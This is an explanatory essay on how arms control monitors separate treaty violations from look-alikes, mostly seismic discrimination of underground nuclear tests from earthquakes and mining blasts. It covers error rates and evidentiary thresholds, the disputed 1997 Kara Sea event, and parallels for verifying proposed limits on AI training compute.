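# Telling violations from innocent look-alikes in arms control monitoring and AI

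## What telling a violation from an innocent look-alike requires

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to set off underground nuclear explosions larger than 150 kilotons of TNT. Politicians later claimed that the Soviet Union had broken the limit, because its largest tests shook distant instruments so strongly. In 1997 a panel of the US National Academies judged that these claims rested on flawed science, because an explosion of a given size produces stronger signals from the main Soviet test site than from the American one in Nevada.

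Arms control monitors often have to tell a treaty violation from a lawful activity or natural event that leaves much the same traces. They may be international inspectors, a national intelligence service or a few academics with good instruments. They usually work from a distance, and sometimes against a government's wishes. Three treaty systems have decades of experience with this problem, and researchers who want verifiable limits on AI development have started to borrow from them.

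### Three bans and what resembles a breach

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bars its members from exploding nuclear devices for military or civilian purposes, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* puts it, and makes no exception for small explosions. Tonga's ratification in July 2026 was the 179th, according to *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026), a release from the CTBTO, the treaty's organisation in Vienna. But the treaty is not in force because certain named states must ratify it first and several have not, as The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) explains. The United States, Russia and China have not ratified it. The treaty nonetheless has a large monitoring network, planned at 170 seismic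 stations and about 150 others that detect sound in the oceans and the air or sample the air for radioactivity. They mostly pick up harmless signals from earthquakes, quarry blasts, collapsing mines, and natural or civilian sources of radioactive material.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, forbids states to develop, make, stockpile or use chemical weapons. It defines a weapon largely by purpose, so a company may lawfully hold a toxic chemical for industry, medicine or research, in amounts that fit the use. Phosgene killed soldiers in the First World War, but chemical companies now use it in bulk to make plastics, so an inspector who finds it at a plastics plant has not yet found a violation.

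Nuclear safeguards are the inspections and bookkeeping that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that states are not turning civilian nuclear material into weapons. Most are based on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any. Civilian nuclear work can look like weapons work because the machines that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. Measurements at a plant that handles nuclear material in bulk also never exactly match its books, so a small shortfall may be theft or ordinary measurement error.

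### Limits on AI training

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights. A training run is the computation that adjusts those weights to build or change the model. Inference is running the finished model to produce outputs, such as a chatbot's answer to a question. Both use the same kinds of chips and data centres.

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a rule applies to a training run. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single step of arithmetic. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) put the most powerful systems of that year at about 10²⁵ operations. The European Union's AI Act used the same figure to trigger extra duties on developers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025),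 a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs alone. Two models already in public use, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, took roughly four and five times the treaty's 10²⁴ limit to train.

Under a rule like that, monitors would have to pick out a forbidden training run from a background of inference and permitted training. (The background is all the permitted or natural activity among which a violation could occur.) Proposals for doing this start with how to tell whether a chip is being used for training or inference.

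No agreement that limits AI training appears to exist as of early December 2026. The nearest things to one are talks and voluntary pledges, none of which caps training. In September the United States and China agreed on a regular AI dialogue and a channel for serious incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Six companies then signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside audits, which creates no regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In November the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury secretary (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

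Proposals are more ambitious. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), outlined legislation with speed limits on AI development, though he called a pause infeasible and undesirable. The forecaster Lifland (2026) replied in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that an international slowdown deal was probably necessary, and described it as still to be negotiated. The engineering professor Fauchet (2026) asked in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* whether companies, governments or an independent body would monitor compliance with such a deal.

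In one of the November proposals, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic's models divide each word into more pieces than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per piece. As in the Nevada problem, the same number would mean different things in two places, and a naive comparison would make Anthropic look much closer to any fixed limit than it was.

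### Detection, identification and the finding of a violation

Monitors detect an event when they notice that something happened, and identify it when they decide what it was. Judging whether it broke the treaty is a further step, which is often someone else's job.

In seismology, identifying an event from distant stations takes a signal about half a magnitude stronger than detecting it does. The National Academies panel estimated that an unconcealed 1-kiloton explosion near China's test site would register at magnitude 4.3 on average. Some would register lower, so a network meant to catch 90 per cent of them has to identify events down to about 4.1, which means detecting events down to about 3.6. Between 3.6 and 4.1, it will detect some events that it cannot reliably identify. Closer stations narrow this gap, and in the panel's best case close it.

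Under both the test-ban treaty and nuclear safeguards, governments decide whether a violation occurred, not the people who run the instruments. The test-ban treaty's data centre sends governments a list of when and where events occurred, without judging what each one was, and they combine it with information from their own satellites and other sources. In nuclear safeguards, IAEA inspectors instead report to a board of member states, which can find a country in non-compliance and refer it to the UN Security Council.

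The dispute over the 150-kiloton limit shows that a finding of violation can go well beyond what the measurements support. The big Soviet tests were easy to detect and recognise as nuclear explosions, but their size was uncertain. By the panel's figures, a 150-kiloton explosion averages magnitude 5.74 in Nevada and 6.12 at Semipalatinsk, the Soviet site in Kazakhstan. A straight line through the panel's Nevada values for 1 and 150 kilotons puts magnitude 6.12 at roughly 400 kilotons. An analyst who used the Nevada scale uncorrected would therefore have read a Soviet test at the legal limit as almost three times the limit. Seismologists were already working out the difference between the sites while politicians were accusing the Soviet Union of violations, and in 1988 the two countries confirmed the corrected science by jointly monitoring explosions.

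### Two kinds of error

Monitors raise a false alarm when they judge a harmless event to be a violation, and they miss a violation when they judge it harmless or never notice it. *Statistical algorithms for a comprehensive test ban treaty discrimination framework*, a report from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, says that a defensible decision about a seismic event requires knowing the rates of both errors. Knowing only that a monitor never misses a violation is not enough, because a monitor who judged every event to be a violation would also miss none.

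Moving the threshold for calling an event a violation lowers either the false alarm rate or the miss rate, but raises the other. In an invented example, monitors condense their evidence into a single score. Harmless events score 0 on average, violations score 3 on average, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the monitors call everything above 2 a violation, they raise a false alarm on about 2 per cent of harmless events and miss about 16 per cent of violations. If they raise the threshold to 3, false alarms drop to about one in a thousand harmless events, but they miss half the violations. If they lower it to 1, they miss only about 2 per cent of violations, but raise false alarms on about 16 per cent of harmless events. To lower both rates, they need a better measurement, one on which the two groups overlap less.

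### When violations are rare

Even a test with a low false alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms if the base rate, the share of examined events that are violations, is low enough. Suppose a network records 10,000 harmless events and one violation every year, and its test has a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. Even if the test never misses a violation, it will raise 10,000 × 0.01 = 100 false alarms a year and one true one, so the chance that any given alarm is real is 1 in 101, or just under 1 per cent.

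The test wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless events. It is easy to confuse this rate with the chance that this alarm is wrong, which is far from 1 per cent. An official who receives the alarm most wants to know that chance.

The base rate of violations also falls as monitors look for smaller ones. The panel noted that the smaller the nuclear tests of concern, the more earthquakes, chemical explosions and other events resemble them. As a rule of thumb, earthquakes become about ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude. Even if monitors could classify small events as accurately as large ones, ten times as many harmless events would mean ten times as many false alarms, and small events tend to be harder to classify.

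One remedy is a second discriminant, a measurement that also tends to differ between violations and look-alikes. In the invented case, the odds that an alarm is real start at 1 to 100. If a second test also wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless events, and its errors are independent of the first's, it leaves about one false alarm a year beside the true one. A third such test would leave one false alarm a century. This is why monitors value evidence of different physical kinds, such as seismic waves together with radioactive gas. If the same odd geology can cause errors in two measurements, combining them helps much less than the multiplication suggests. Requiring every test to agree also means missing more violations. If each of three tests catches 90 per cent of violations, all three together catch only about 73 per cent.

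The other remedy is to work in stages. Nobody can send inspectors to 10,000 places a year, but a team of analysts can look closely at 101 events. The first screen can therefore be cheap and lenient, letting false alarms through in order to miss little, with slower and more expensive methods used only on the events that remain. In the test-ban network, 50 primary seismic stations send data continuously, and the data centre requests data from 120 auxiliary stations when it needs more information about an event. A government that is still suspicious can ask for an on-site inspection if the event has been located to within an area of 1,000 square kilometres. Even so, the panel expected that a few "problem events" would always remain unresolved.

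### Violators who adapt

Nobody controls what an earthquake's signal looks like, so a false alarm rate that seismologists have measured on thousands of past earthquakes in a region should hold reasonably well for the next thousand.

The rate of missed violations is not stable in this way, because a violator can choose the time, place and scale of a violation and can read the published literature on how monitors will look for it. The records used to calibrate the seismic scales come from known test sites and announced explosions. They are a poor guide to how often a network would miss a test that someone had tried to muffle or hide behind another event, so the panel treated evasion as a separate problem. Wasil and colleagues also assume an adversary who is hiding unauthorised data centres or training runs. They conclude that no single method is foolproof and that several should cover one another's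 weaknesses.

That conclusion is still encouraging, because a violator has to evade every method at once, and concealment from one can expose the violation to another. The panel observed, for instance, that anyone preparing to muffle an underground test would also have to account for satellite images and escaping radioactivity. Monitoring can also deter violations without being certain to detect them, as long as the risk of exposure outweighs what the violator would gain.

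Innocent parties also adapt to monitoring. Companies guard trade secrets and armies guard military ones, so refusing an inspection is weaker evidence of guilt than it looks. Seismologists looking for nuclear tests may have an easier job in this respect, because earthquakes don't change in response to monitoring.

### What a false accusation costs

The panel said false alarms do political and economic harm. A false accusation can sour relations with a state that has kept its word, and it makes the accuser less credible when a real violation turns up. It can also weaken the restraint that the treaty exists to protect. Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, reported that in late 2025 President Trump accused Russia and China of conducting nuclear tests, which both deny, and the United States and Russia threatened to resume their own. The UN's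 disarmament chief warned that any resumption could set off reciprocal tests and an arms race.

The evidentiary threshold is how strong the evidence must be to justify an accusation. It depends on the harm done by a false accusation, F, and by an unanswered violation, M. In the simplest model, accusing makes sense when the probability of a violation is greater than F / (F + M). If the two harms are equal, the evidence must make a violation more likely than not. A single alarm from the invented network has a 1-in-101 chance of being real, so it would justify an accusation only if an unanswered violation did more than 100 times as much harm as a false accusation.

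The same formula explains why monitors can reasonably act on weak evidence if the action is mild. Asking for more data or a site visit harms an innocent state far less than a public charge does, so the threshold for asking can be far lower. The formula also shows where AI negotiators would probably disagree. Scher and colleagues hold that nobody can be allowed to build superintelligence even once, which makes M enormous and would justify intervening on slight suspicion. A government that thinks the danger is smaller, or that fears for its lawful data centres, would want much stronger evidence first.

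## Separating underground explosions from earthquakes

An underground explosion pushes the surrounding rock outward in every direction. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other along a fault, so the nearby ground moves away from the source in some directions and towards it in others. Explosions and earthquakes therefore send out different mixes of seismic waves, and most seismic discriminants measure that mix.

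Two kinds of seismic wave, P waves and S waves, travel through the body of the Earth. In a P wave, rock moves back and forth along the direction of travel. In an S wave, it moves from side to side, and the wave travels at about 60 per cent of the P wave's speed. Surface waves travel along the top of the ground. In theory, an explosion makes only P waves and one type of surface wave, the Rayleigh wave. An earthquake is a shearing motion, so it makes strong S waves and surface waves.

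Real explosions can produce shear (S) waves too. Taylor (1995), in *A Review of Broadband Regional Discrimination Studies of NTS Explosions*, a Los Alamos paper on the Nevada Test Site (NTS), gives several reasons. For example, an explosion can release strain that had already built up in the rock, and uneven ground near the source can scatter surface waves into the crust as S waves. Seismologists therefore can't just check whether S waves are present. They have to compare the amounts, which sometimes overlap for explosions and earthquakes.

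### The monitoring network and its data centre

Seismic stations make up slightly more than half of the test-ban treaty's International Monitoring System. The rest, according to Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues (2012) in *CTBTO*, are 11 stations that detect sound in the ocean, 60 that detect infrasound (sound too low to hear) in the air, and 80 that sample the air for radioactive material. Thirty of the 50 primary seismic stations are arrays, which are groups of seismometers up to 60 kilometres across. A wave reaches each seismometer at a slightly different time, and the delays show which direction it came from. Adding the records together after correcting for these delays also makes a faint signal stand out from the noise.

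Seismic waves can show that an explosion took place, but confirming that it was nuclear requires detecting radioactive material. After North Korea's first declared nuclear test, in 2006, air samples contained radioactive debris. According to the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), nobody detected any after the second test, in 2009, although the seismic evidence for an explosion was clear.

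At the International Data Centre in Vienna, software groups incoming signals into candidate events, and analysts review them. *Using Machine Learning to Improve the Efficiency and Effectiveness*, by Procopio, Young and Lewis, reports 421,244 candidates between 1999 and 2009. Analysts rejected 53 per cent of them and added 30,606 events that the software had missed, which made up 13 per cent of the final list. These were errors in detecting events, not in telling explosions from earthquakes.

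The final list averaged about 64 events a day, far too many for governments to investigate individually, so the centre screens it. *Seismology and CTBT Verification* (Richards, 2000) explains that screening out an event means finding that it appears to lack the features of a nuclear explosion. The centre treats every event as a possible explosion until some measurement rules that out. Many ordinary earthquakes therefore stay on the list, and their presence there is not evidence of a violation. Governments remain responsible for identifying events because this takes political as well as technical judgement.

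### Location and depth

The simplest discriminant is the event's location. About 70 per cent of earthquakes occur under the ocean. Drilling deep enough into the seabed to contain a nuclear explosion would be so difficult that Richards rules it out for most areas. That leaves an explosion in the water, which would produce very loud underwater sound. If an event was confidently located offshore and the ocean stations recorded no such sound, the centre can screen it out.

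Depth can also rule out an explosion. Nobody can place a bomb 50 kilometres down, and in practice an event confidently deeper than 10 kilometres is of no concern. Seismologists can find the depth from an echo. Some of the P wave goes up from the source, bounces off the surface and follows the direct wave to the station. In rock where P waves travel at 6 kilometres a second, the echo from a source 10 kilometres down arrives about 3.3 seconds after the direct wave. At 1 kilometre the delay is only a third of a second, and the echo can be lost in the first pulse.

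Analysts can rule out an explosion if an event was deep enough, but a shallow event could still be an earthquake, since many earthquakes are shallow. Depth is also more useful in some regions than in others. Near Lop Nor, the Chinese test site, every earthquake from 2000 to 2008 whose depth was well determined was at least 5 kilometres down, deeper than any past nuclear test. Most earthquakes near the Nevada site are shallower, and analysts there do better with other methods.

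### Body waves against surface waves

Seismologists calculate one magnitude, mb, from P waves, which travel through the Earth's interior, and another, Ms, from surface waves. Both scales are logarithmic, so a difference of one unit means a tenfold difference in the size of the wave. At the same mb, a shallow earthquake usually has a larger Ms than an explosion. Coyne and colleagues called this comparison the data centre's most effective screening criterion.

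The screening line has the form

Ms = mb − c

where analysts set the constant c from the records of past explosions. If an event's Ms is far enough above the line, the centre screens it out as an earthquake. The slope of 1 is a revision. North Korea's tests in 2006 and 2009 produced unusually strong surface waves for explosions of their size. The data centre's averages for the 2009 test were an mb of 4.5 and an Ms of 3.6, very close to the line then in use. The centre kept the event on its list, but only just.

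Anderson, Patton and colleagues (2011), in *Sources of Error and the Statistical Formulation of Ms*, used that near miss to show how averaging can mislead. They divided the error in an event's Ms − mb into two parts. Station noise differs from one station to the next, so it shrinks as more stations contribute. Model error comes from wrong assumptions about things like the depth of the source or the rock around it. It affects all the stations together, and averaging does nothing to it. With n stations, the standard error is

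√(model variance + station variance / n)

If readings at single stations scatter by 0.3 magnitude units, the average of 27 stations scatters by only about 0.06, and an analyst who leaves out model error will be far too sure of the result. Roughly this happened when the team applied the test to the 2009 explosion, which had readings from 27 stations. Without the model error term, the calculation rejected the explosion hypothesis with near certainty and screened out a declared nuclear test. With the term, the p-value was 0.15, meaning that about 15 per cent of explosions would look at least this much like earthquakes, so the test did not screen the event out. The team had calibrated the test on 59 earlier explosions and 129 earthquakes and mining events.

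The criterion has other weaknesses. Deep earthquakes also produce weak surface waves, although the depth rule can deal with those. Certain shallow earthquakes, in which one block of rock rides up over another, are harder to screen out. *Calculating Full Moment Tensor Solutions using Earthquake and Announced Nuclear Test Datasets* (Ogden, Selby and colleagues, 2025) describes them as very explosion-like, with simple waveforms and the wrong balance of magnitudes for an earthquake. *Towards a physical understanding of the mb:Ms Event Screening Criterion* (Selby, 2015) cited the North Korean tests and conceded that nobody yet fully understood the physics behind the criterion.

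Estimates of the share of events that the comparison screens out vary with the events considered. In an early study that Richards cites, it screened out about 80 per cent of shallow events and no explosions. Ogden and colleagues, citing a 2012 analysis, put the share at about 40 per cent of events. Both estimates leave many events that need another method.

### Small events and nearby stations

Surface waves from small events are hard to detect above the background noise. Taylor reports that analysts often could not measure them for Nevada explosions below about magnitude 3.5 to 4. The data centre's screening analysis covers only events with a body-wave magnitude (mb) above 3.5.

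Distance causes much of this difficulty. P waves that travel through the deep Earth weaken little between about 2,500 and 9,000 kilometres, so a country can monitor a large neighbour from outside its borders. When an explosion is below a kiloton, these waves are often strong enough to detect but usually too weak to identify their source. Stations within about 1,600 kilometres pick up high-frequency waves that travel through the crust and the rock just beneath it. By the National Research Council's figures, these stations lower the detection threshold from about magnitude 3.8 to 2.8 in places of interest. But the crust is the most complicated part of the route and can badly distort the waves.

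The main discriminant at these distances is the ratio of P to S waves. Analysts filter the record to a band of high frequencies, often 6 to 8 cycles per second, and divide the size of the P wave by the size of the S wave. Explosions usually give a higher ratio than earthquakes. In the Nevada studies, a similar comparison was inconclusive at lower frequencies and worked much better at 6 to 8 cycles per second. Walter, Dodge and colleagues found that ratios measured at frequencies above about 2 cycles per second separated all six of North Korea's declared tests from natural earthquakes in the region.

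The ratio depends on the route the waves travel as well as on their source. In parts of the Middle East, S waves fade faster than P waves, which can make an earthquake look more like an explosion. Seismologists correct for this using records of earlier earthquakes along similar routes. A region with many earthquakes is therefore more work to monitor but easier to calibrate. Iran has a magnitude 4 earthquake about once a week on average, while North Korea has one only every few years.

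### The moment tensor

The direction in which the ground first moves also helps separate explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes outward in all directions, so the first P wave should move the ground upward at every station. An earthquake moves it upward at some stations and downward at others. Of 20 events near Lop Nor, seven produced a clear downward first movement at Urumqi, about 250 kilometres away, which marks them as earthquakes. Distant stations usually record only upward first movements from earthquakes in that area, so this test can't distinguish them from explosions at those stations.

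A moment tensor extends this idea to the whole record. It is a symmetric three-by-three table that describes the forces at the source, and only six of its nine numbers are independent. For a pure explosion, the three numbers on the diagonal are equal and positive. For a pure slip, with suitable axes, they are something like 1, 0 and −1, which add up to zero because the rock changes shape without changing volume. A third of the diagonal's sum therefore measures the expansion, and it is negative in a collapse.

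To find the tensor, analysts calculate the seismogram that each component would produce in a model of the local rock, then find the combination that best matches the recorded seismograms. Ogden and colleagues, at the British nuclear monitoring group AWE Blacknest, did this for North Korea's six declared tests, five earthquakes and one collapse. The expanding component made up at least half of the solution for every test. The solutions were mainly slip for the earthquakes and mainly contraction for the collapse, so the three groups separated cleanly.

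But the collapse also showed that modest changes in processing can change such a result. When the team used a different range of frequencies, the best solution was an explosion, with a poorer but still reasonable fit to the records. When they used the station timings from the preceding nuclear test, the best solution resembled an earthquake, but the fit was bad. Part of the problem is that surface waves carry little information about some components of the source when it is shallow, as any nuclear test would be. Alvizuri (2025), of the Norwegian seismic institute NORSAR, proposes calculating a probability for each type of source instead of reporting a single best answer, which seems sensible when that answer is so sensitive to processing.

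### Mining blasts and collapses

Even a perfect method for telling explosions from earthquakes would not distinguish nuclear tests from mining blasts. The mining industry uses several million tons of chemical explosives a year. Below about magnitude 4, its blasts can look like small nuclear tests on all the usual measures, with shallow depth, weak surface waves and a high P-to-S ratio.

The timing of commercial blasts helps distinguish them from nuclear tests. Miners usually set off many small charges with short delays between them, which breaks rock more efficiently and shakes the surroundings less than firing them all at once. If the charges go off every tenth of a second, their waves reinforce each other at 10 cycles per second and its multiples and partly cancel at frequencies in between. A nearby station with a high sampling rate can record this pattern, which a single nuclear explosion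 would not produce. Blasts at the surface also make infrasound. The infrasound from North Korea's 2009 test was very weak compared with its seismic waves, which helped rule out a blast in an open pit.

A chemical explosion fired all at once is the hardest to tell from a small nuclear test, since their seismic waves may be identical. The treaty provides for members to voluntarily share information about chemical explosions of 300 tonnes or more and to identify those fired in a single shot. At close range, seismologists can at least tell a buried single blast from a small earthquake. *Discrimination of Small Earthquakes and Buried Single-Fired Chemical Explosions at Local Distances* covers stations within 150 kilometres and compares a magnitude based on the size of the shaking with one based on its duration.

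Mines and the ground above old nuclear tests can also collapse. These collapses are not slips along a fault, so a test built to choose between earthquakes and explosions can easily misclassify them. Walter and colleagues found that they could separate out the collapses that follow explosions by comparing low-frequency and high-frequency S waves in addition to using the P-to-S ratio.

### How often the methods are wrong

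The most useful older figures come from Nevada, where researchers know for certain which events were nuclear tests. Taylor and his colleagues studied 233 explosions and 130 earthquakes in the western United States, with magnitudes from about 2.5 to 6.5, recorded at four stations 200 to 400 kilometres from the test site. They tried twelve discriminants separately and then in combination.

Single discriminants performed poorly. Their error rates ran from a few per cent up to 40 per cent at individual stations, and up to 25 per cent when the team averaged across the network. These figures cover only events that gave a usable measurement, generally 50 to 75 per cent of the total. Combining discriminants worked much better. At individual stations, the combined method missed 3 to 10 per cent of explosions and raised false alarms on 4 to 26 per cent of earthquakes. With all four stations together,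 it missed 0 to 2 per cent and raised false alarms on 3 to 4 per cent. Errors were more common below magnitude 4.

All the explosions came from one test site, so these results are probably too optimistic. Taylor acknowledges that explosions spread more widely across the western United States might have varied more and been harder to classify.

The best recent figures also rely on American tests. *Seismic moment tensor classification using elliptical distribution functions on the hypersphere* (Hoggard and colleagues, 2024) used 140 known explosions and 1,149 earthquakes. The team scaled each moment tensor to a standard size, so that its six numbers became a point on the surface of a sphere in six dimensions. Earlier methods assumed that explosions formed a round cluster on this surface. The team found that both the explosion and earthquake clusters were stretched, fitted elliptical shapes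 to them, and calculated which cluster a new point more probably belonged to.

This raised the share of explosions that the method classified correctly from 82 to 99 per cent, according to the Royal Astronomical Society's press release *End of nuclear secrecy?*. The number of missed explosions fell from about 25 to two. The two still missed were Crowdie, a nuclear test in May 1983, and DAG-1, a chemical explosion in a deep borehole in July 2018. The method also classified 98 per cent of earthquakes correctly and identified all six North Korean tests, including some that earlier moment tensor methods had got wrong.

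The press release's headline overstates the result by calling underground tests "99% detectable". The figure is for identification, and it covers only explosions that stations recorded well enough for someone to calculate a moment tensor. If the 2 per cent false alarm rate held for all 64 events a day on the data centre's list, the method would wrongly flag about 470 events a year. Hoggard's team offers it as a fast screen to use alongside other measurements, and it looks very useful in that role. Vipul Silwal, a seismologist outside the team, told the magazine Eos that he would like to see the method tested on synthetic data, because researchers had partly assumed that the events labelled as earthquakes were natural.

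### Choosing which error to risk

Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, in *Statistical Frameworks for Seismic Discrimination*, a paper from the Pacific Northwest Laboratory, set out a rule for trading false alarms against misses. The aim is to minimise the expected cost of mistakes:

cost of a false alarm × share of earthquakes × false alarm rate + cost of a miss × share of explosions × miss rate

Suppose that earthquakes outnumber explosions 10,000 to one and that a miss is 10,000 times as harmful as a false alarm. The two factors cancel, and the best threshold is the one with the lowest sum of the two error rates. If a miss is only 100 times as harmful, the threshold should move towards fewer false alarms. Seismologists can measure the error rates and guess the shares of earthquakes and explosions, but weighing the harm of each error is, as Taylor says, wholly a political matter.

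The Pacific Northwest paper also explains how published error rates can be too low. If researchers train a method only on clean records, they will seriously misjudge how it performs on messy ones. If all the large events in the training data are explosions, the method may simply learn to recognise size. The laboratory later compared eight algorithms in *Statistical algorithms for a comprehensive test ban treaty discrimination framework* and judged classification trees suitable for automated use. A tree sorts events through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a wave ratio exceeds a set value, so an analyst can trace how it reached an answer.

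Newer machine learning methods are harder to inspect. In an early trial at the data centre's main bottleneck, Procopio and colleagues trained a random forest, which pools the votes of many decision trees, to remove the software's false candidates before analysts saw them. It was right 83 per cent of the time, but it would have discarded about 18 per cent of the genuine events, and the team judged it not good enough to use. Richards had written in 2000 that simple methods are stable and easy to explain to people without technical training, while more effective ones need expert judgement and change from year to year. A government accused of a secret nuclear test would presumably prefer evidence from the simple methods.

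### A missed explosion and a fallen roof

Taylor examines two events that the Nevada methods got wrong. The missed violation was QUESO, an American nuclear test. Earthquakes in the region usually have more high-frequency energy than explosions of the same size, so the discriminant that failed compares low and high frequencies within a single type of shear wave. QUESO had too much high-frequency energy and was grouped with the earthquakes.

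The ground just above the explosion was unusually loose. To find out whether this caused the miss, researchers compared QUESO with PERA, a nearby test of similar size and depth. Instruments 90 metres from the explosions recorded nearly the same difference between the two as a station 400 kilometres away, so the difference arose at the source and not along the path the seismic waves travelled. Taylor wants to know whether a country conducting a test could control the cause of a miss like this, because that would give it a possible way to cheat.

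The false alarm was a magnitude 3.5 event in Utah on 14 May 1981, which the combined method consistently classified as an explosion. It had little high-frequency energy, weak shear waves and a high mb compared with its Ms. It also came from a coal-mining area, so researchers contacted the mine's operator. The engineers kept no records of collapses, but they vividly remembered a major one that day, in a room that might have been 150 metres across. Taylor then modelled a roof falling about 4 metres, the thickness of the coal seam, and hitting the floor a second later. The calculated seismograms matched the real ones quite well.

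He admitted that the model was simple and that other models might fit too. He thought the event would probably have remained unresolved without the information about the mine. The decisive evidence came from a few engineers' memories, and monitors could hardly count on getting such evidence from a hostile country.

### What remains unexplained

By 2012, the National Research Council panel put the number of problem events, which seismologists can't readily classify, at fewer than about one a year. That is few enough to make on-site inspections feasible if the treaty were in force. The panel credited high-frequency data, which had improved the ability to tell explosions from earthquakes by a factor of ten or more. But the count depends on how small an event has to be before it can go unexplained.

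One such event, of magnitude 4.3, occurred near Lop Nor on 13 March 2003. Data from distant stations were not enough to identify it. Later studies identified it as an earthquake from its P-to-S ratio, its depth (calculated from an echo), its moment tensor and a downward first movement at Urumqi. Comparing the magnitudes supported this conclusion only in some versions of the calculation. Part of the evidence that cleared China therefore came from a station in China, Urumqi, whose records were openly available after a delay of about a month.

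## Two disputed tremors: the Kara Sea in 1997 and North Korea in 2010

Early on 16 August 1997, seismic stations in northern Europe and Russia recorded a small event near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where the Soviet Union tested nuclear weapons until 1990. Russia had signed the test-ban treaty a year earlier, and American intelligence was already watching the test site. Satellite photographs showed test equipment going into the ground and cables running from the holes to nearby buildings. *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation* (Smith, 1997) quoted an analyst who called the activity on 14 and 16 August "a dead ringer" for past tests.

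Russia said it was doing weapons experiments that involved no nuclear fission. *False Accusations, Undetected Tests and Implications for the CTB Treaty* (van der Vink, Park and colleagues, 1998) explains that such experiments use ordinary explosives to compress plutonium or similar material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The treaty allows them, and the United States was doing them in Nevada. The preparations look almost the same as those for a nuclear test. The activity that satellites detected and the tremor that seismometers recorded just afterward were therefore probably both innocent look-alikes.

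On 18 August about ten specialists from several American agencies met at the CIA's request. They threw out the signals from the Russian and Swedish stations because they thought the sensors were badly calibrated. From the remaining signals they concluded that the event was probably at sea but could have been at the test site. The alert to policymakers omitted that doubt and mistakenly listed the coordinates of an earlier Russian nuclear test. Two days later the United States formally complained to Moscow about a probable nuclear explosion. Russia denied it and, according to RFE/RL, demanded an apology.

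### Locating the event

Computers at the treaty's prototype data centre, then in Virginia, had got the location roughly right within about an hour. They placed the event in the Kara Sea even though the best-placed station, an array in northern Norway, was down for repairs. Richards and Kim (1997), two Columbia University seismologists writing in *Nature*, noted that the area of uncertainty lay entirely at sea even when analysts assumed different structures for the Earth's interior.

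The American analysts went wrong partly because of how seismologists measure distance. The delay between the P waves and the slower S waves grows with distance, like the gap between lightning and thunder. The delay at one station gives the distance to the source but not the direction. A Finnish station in the American network was almost equally far from the test site and the real source, so the delay it recorded for the new event nearly matched the one for the last Soviet test, in 1990.

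Another Finnish station, Kevo, was outside the official network but had openly available data. The delay there was about eight seconds longer than for the 1990 test. This put the event about 80 kilometres further from Kevo than the test site, which was enough on its own to rule the site out.

Prior suspicion also did much to mislead analysts. A Pentagon official told Smith that the activity at the site had left the intelligence agencies "spring-loaded" to conclude that Russia had tested. An earthquake during that activity looked damning because earthquakes there were rare. Sykes (1997), in *Small Earthquake Near Russian Test Site Leads to U.S. Charges of Cheating*, counted five small ones on or near the islands in 11 years, so the chance of one on any given day was only about 1 in 800. But the Russians had been busy at the site for months, which gave analysts many days on which to notice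 a coincidence. In 1996, anonymous officials had made a similar accusation, telling *The Washington Times* that Russia had carried out a secret test that January, but the tremor in question was more than 200 kilometres from the site.

The first estimates of the event's size were also too high. Pentagon officials spoke of 100 to 1,000 tons of TNT. The data centre had averaged a magnitude of 3.9 from just two stations, and Scandinavian stations record unusually strong waves from Novaya Zemlya because the old rock between the two regions transmits them well. After correcting for this, Sykes got a magnitude of 3.25, or about 50 tons if the event had been an underground nuclear test. The accusations over the 150-kiloton limit had arisen partly from neglecting the same kind of geological difference.

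### Earthquake or explosion

Richards and Kim considered the location almost enough to identify the event. The sea there is about 400 metres deep, and a nuclear test under it would have needed a vast drilling operation or left other traces, such as underwater sound. They also found that, at the Kevo station, the event had weaker P waves relative to its S waves than nuclear explosions did, as expected of an earthquake. *The 16 August 1997 Novaya Zemlya seismic event* (1997), a Los Alamos study, found that this ratio placed the event among the region's earthquakes at frequencies above 4 cycles per second.

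Norwegian seismologists then searched records from Spitsbergen by eye and found an aftershock, a magnitude 2.6 event from the same place just over four hours after the first. Earthquakes often have aftershocks, but Richards and Kim argued that any aftershock of a small nuclear test at Novaya Zemlya would be too weak to detect. Sykes reports that some people responded by imagining two bombs buried in the seabed.

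But the Norwegians themselves wouldn't call the event an earthquake. Ringdal, Kværna and colleagues (1997), in *The seismic event near Novaya Zemlya on 16 August 1997*, judged the P-to-S evidence inconclusive. Ringdal, Kremenetskaya and colleagues (1998), in *Seismic monitoring of the Barents/Kara sea region*, gave two reasons. First, two sensors less than 30 kilometres apart had recorded ratios that differed by a factor of four for the same nuclear explosion. Second, the ratio rose with the size of the explosion. Richards and Kim had compared a small event with larger explosions, and in such a comparison even a small explosion might look like an earthquake.

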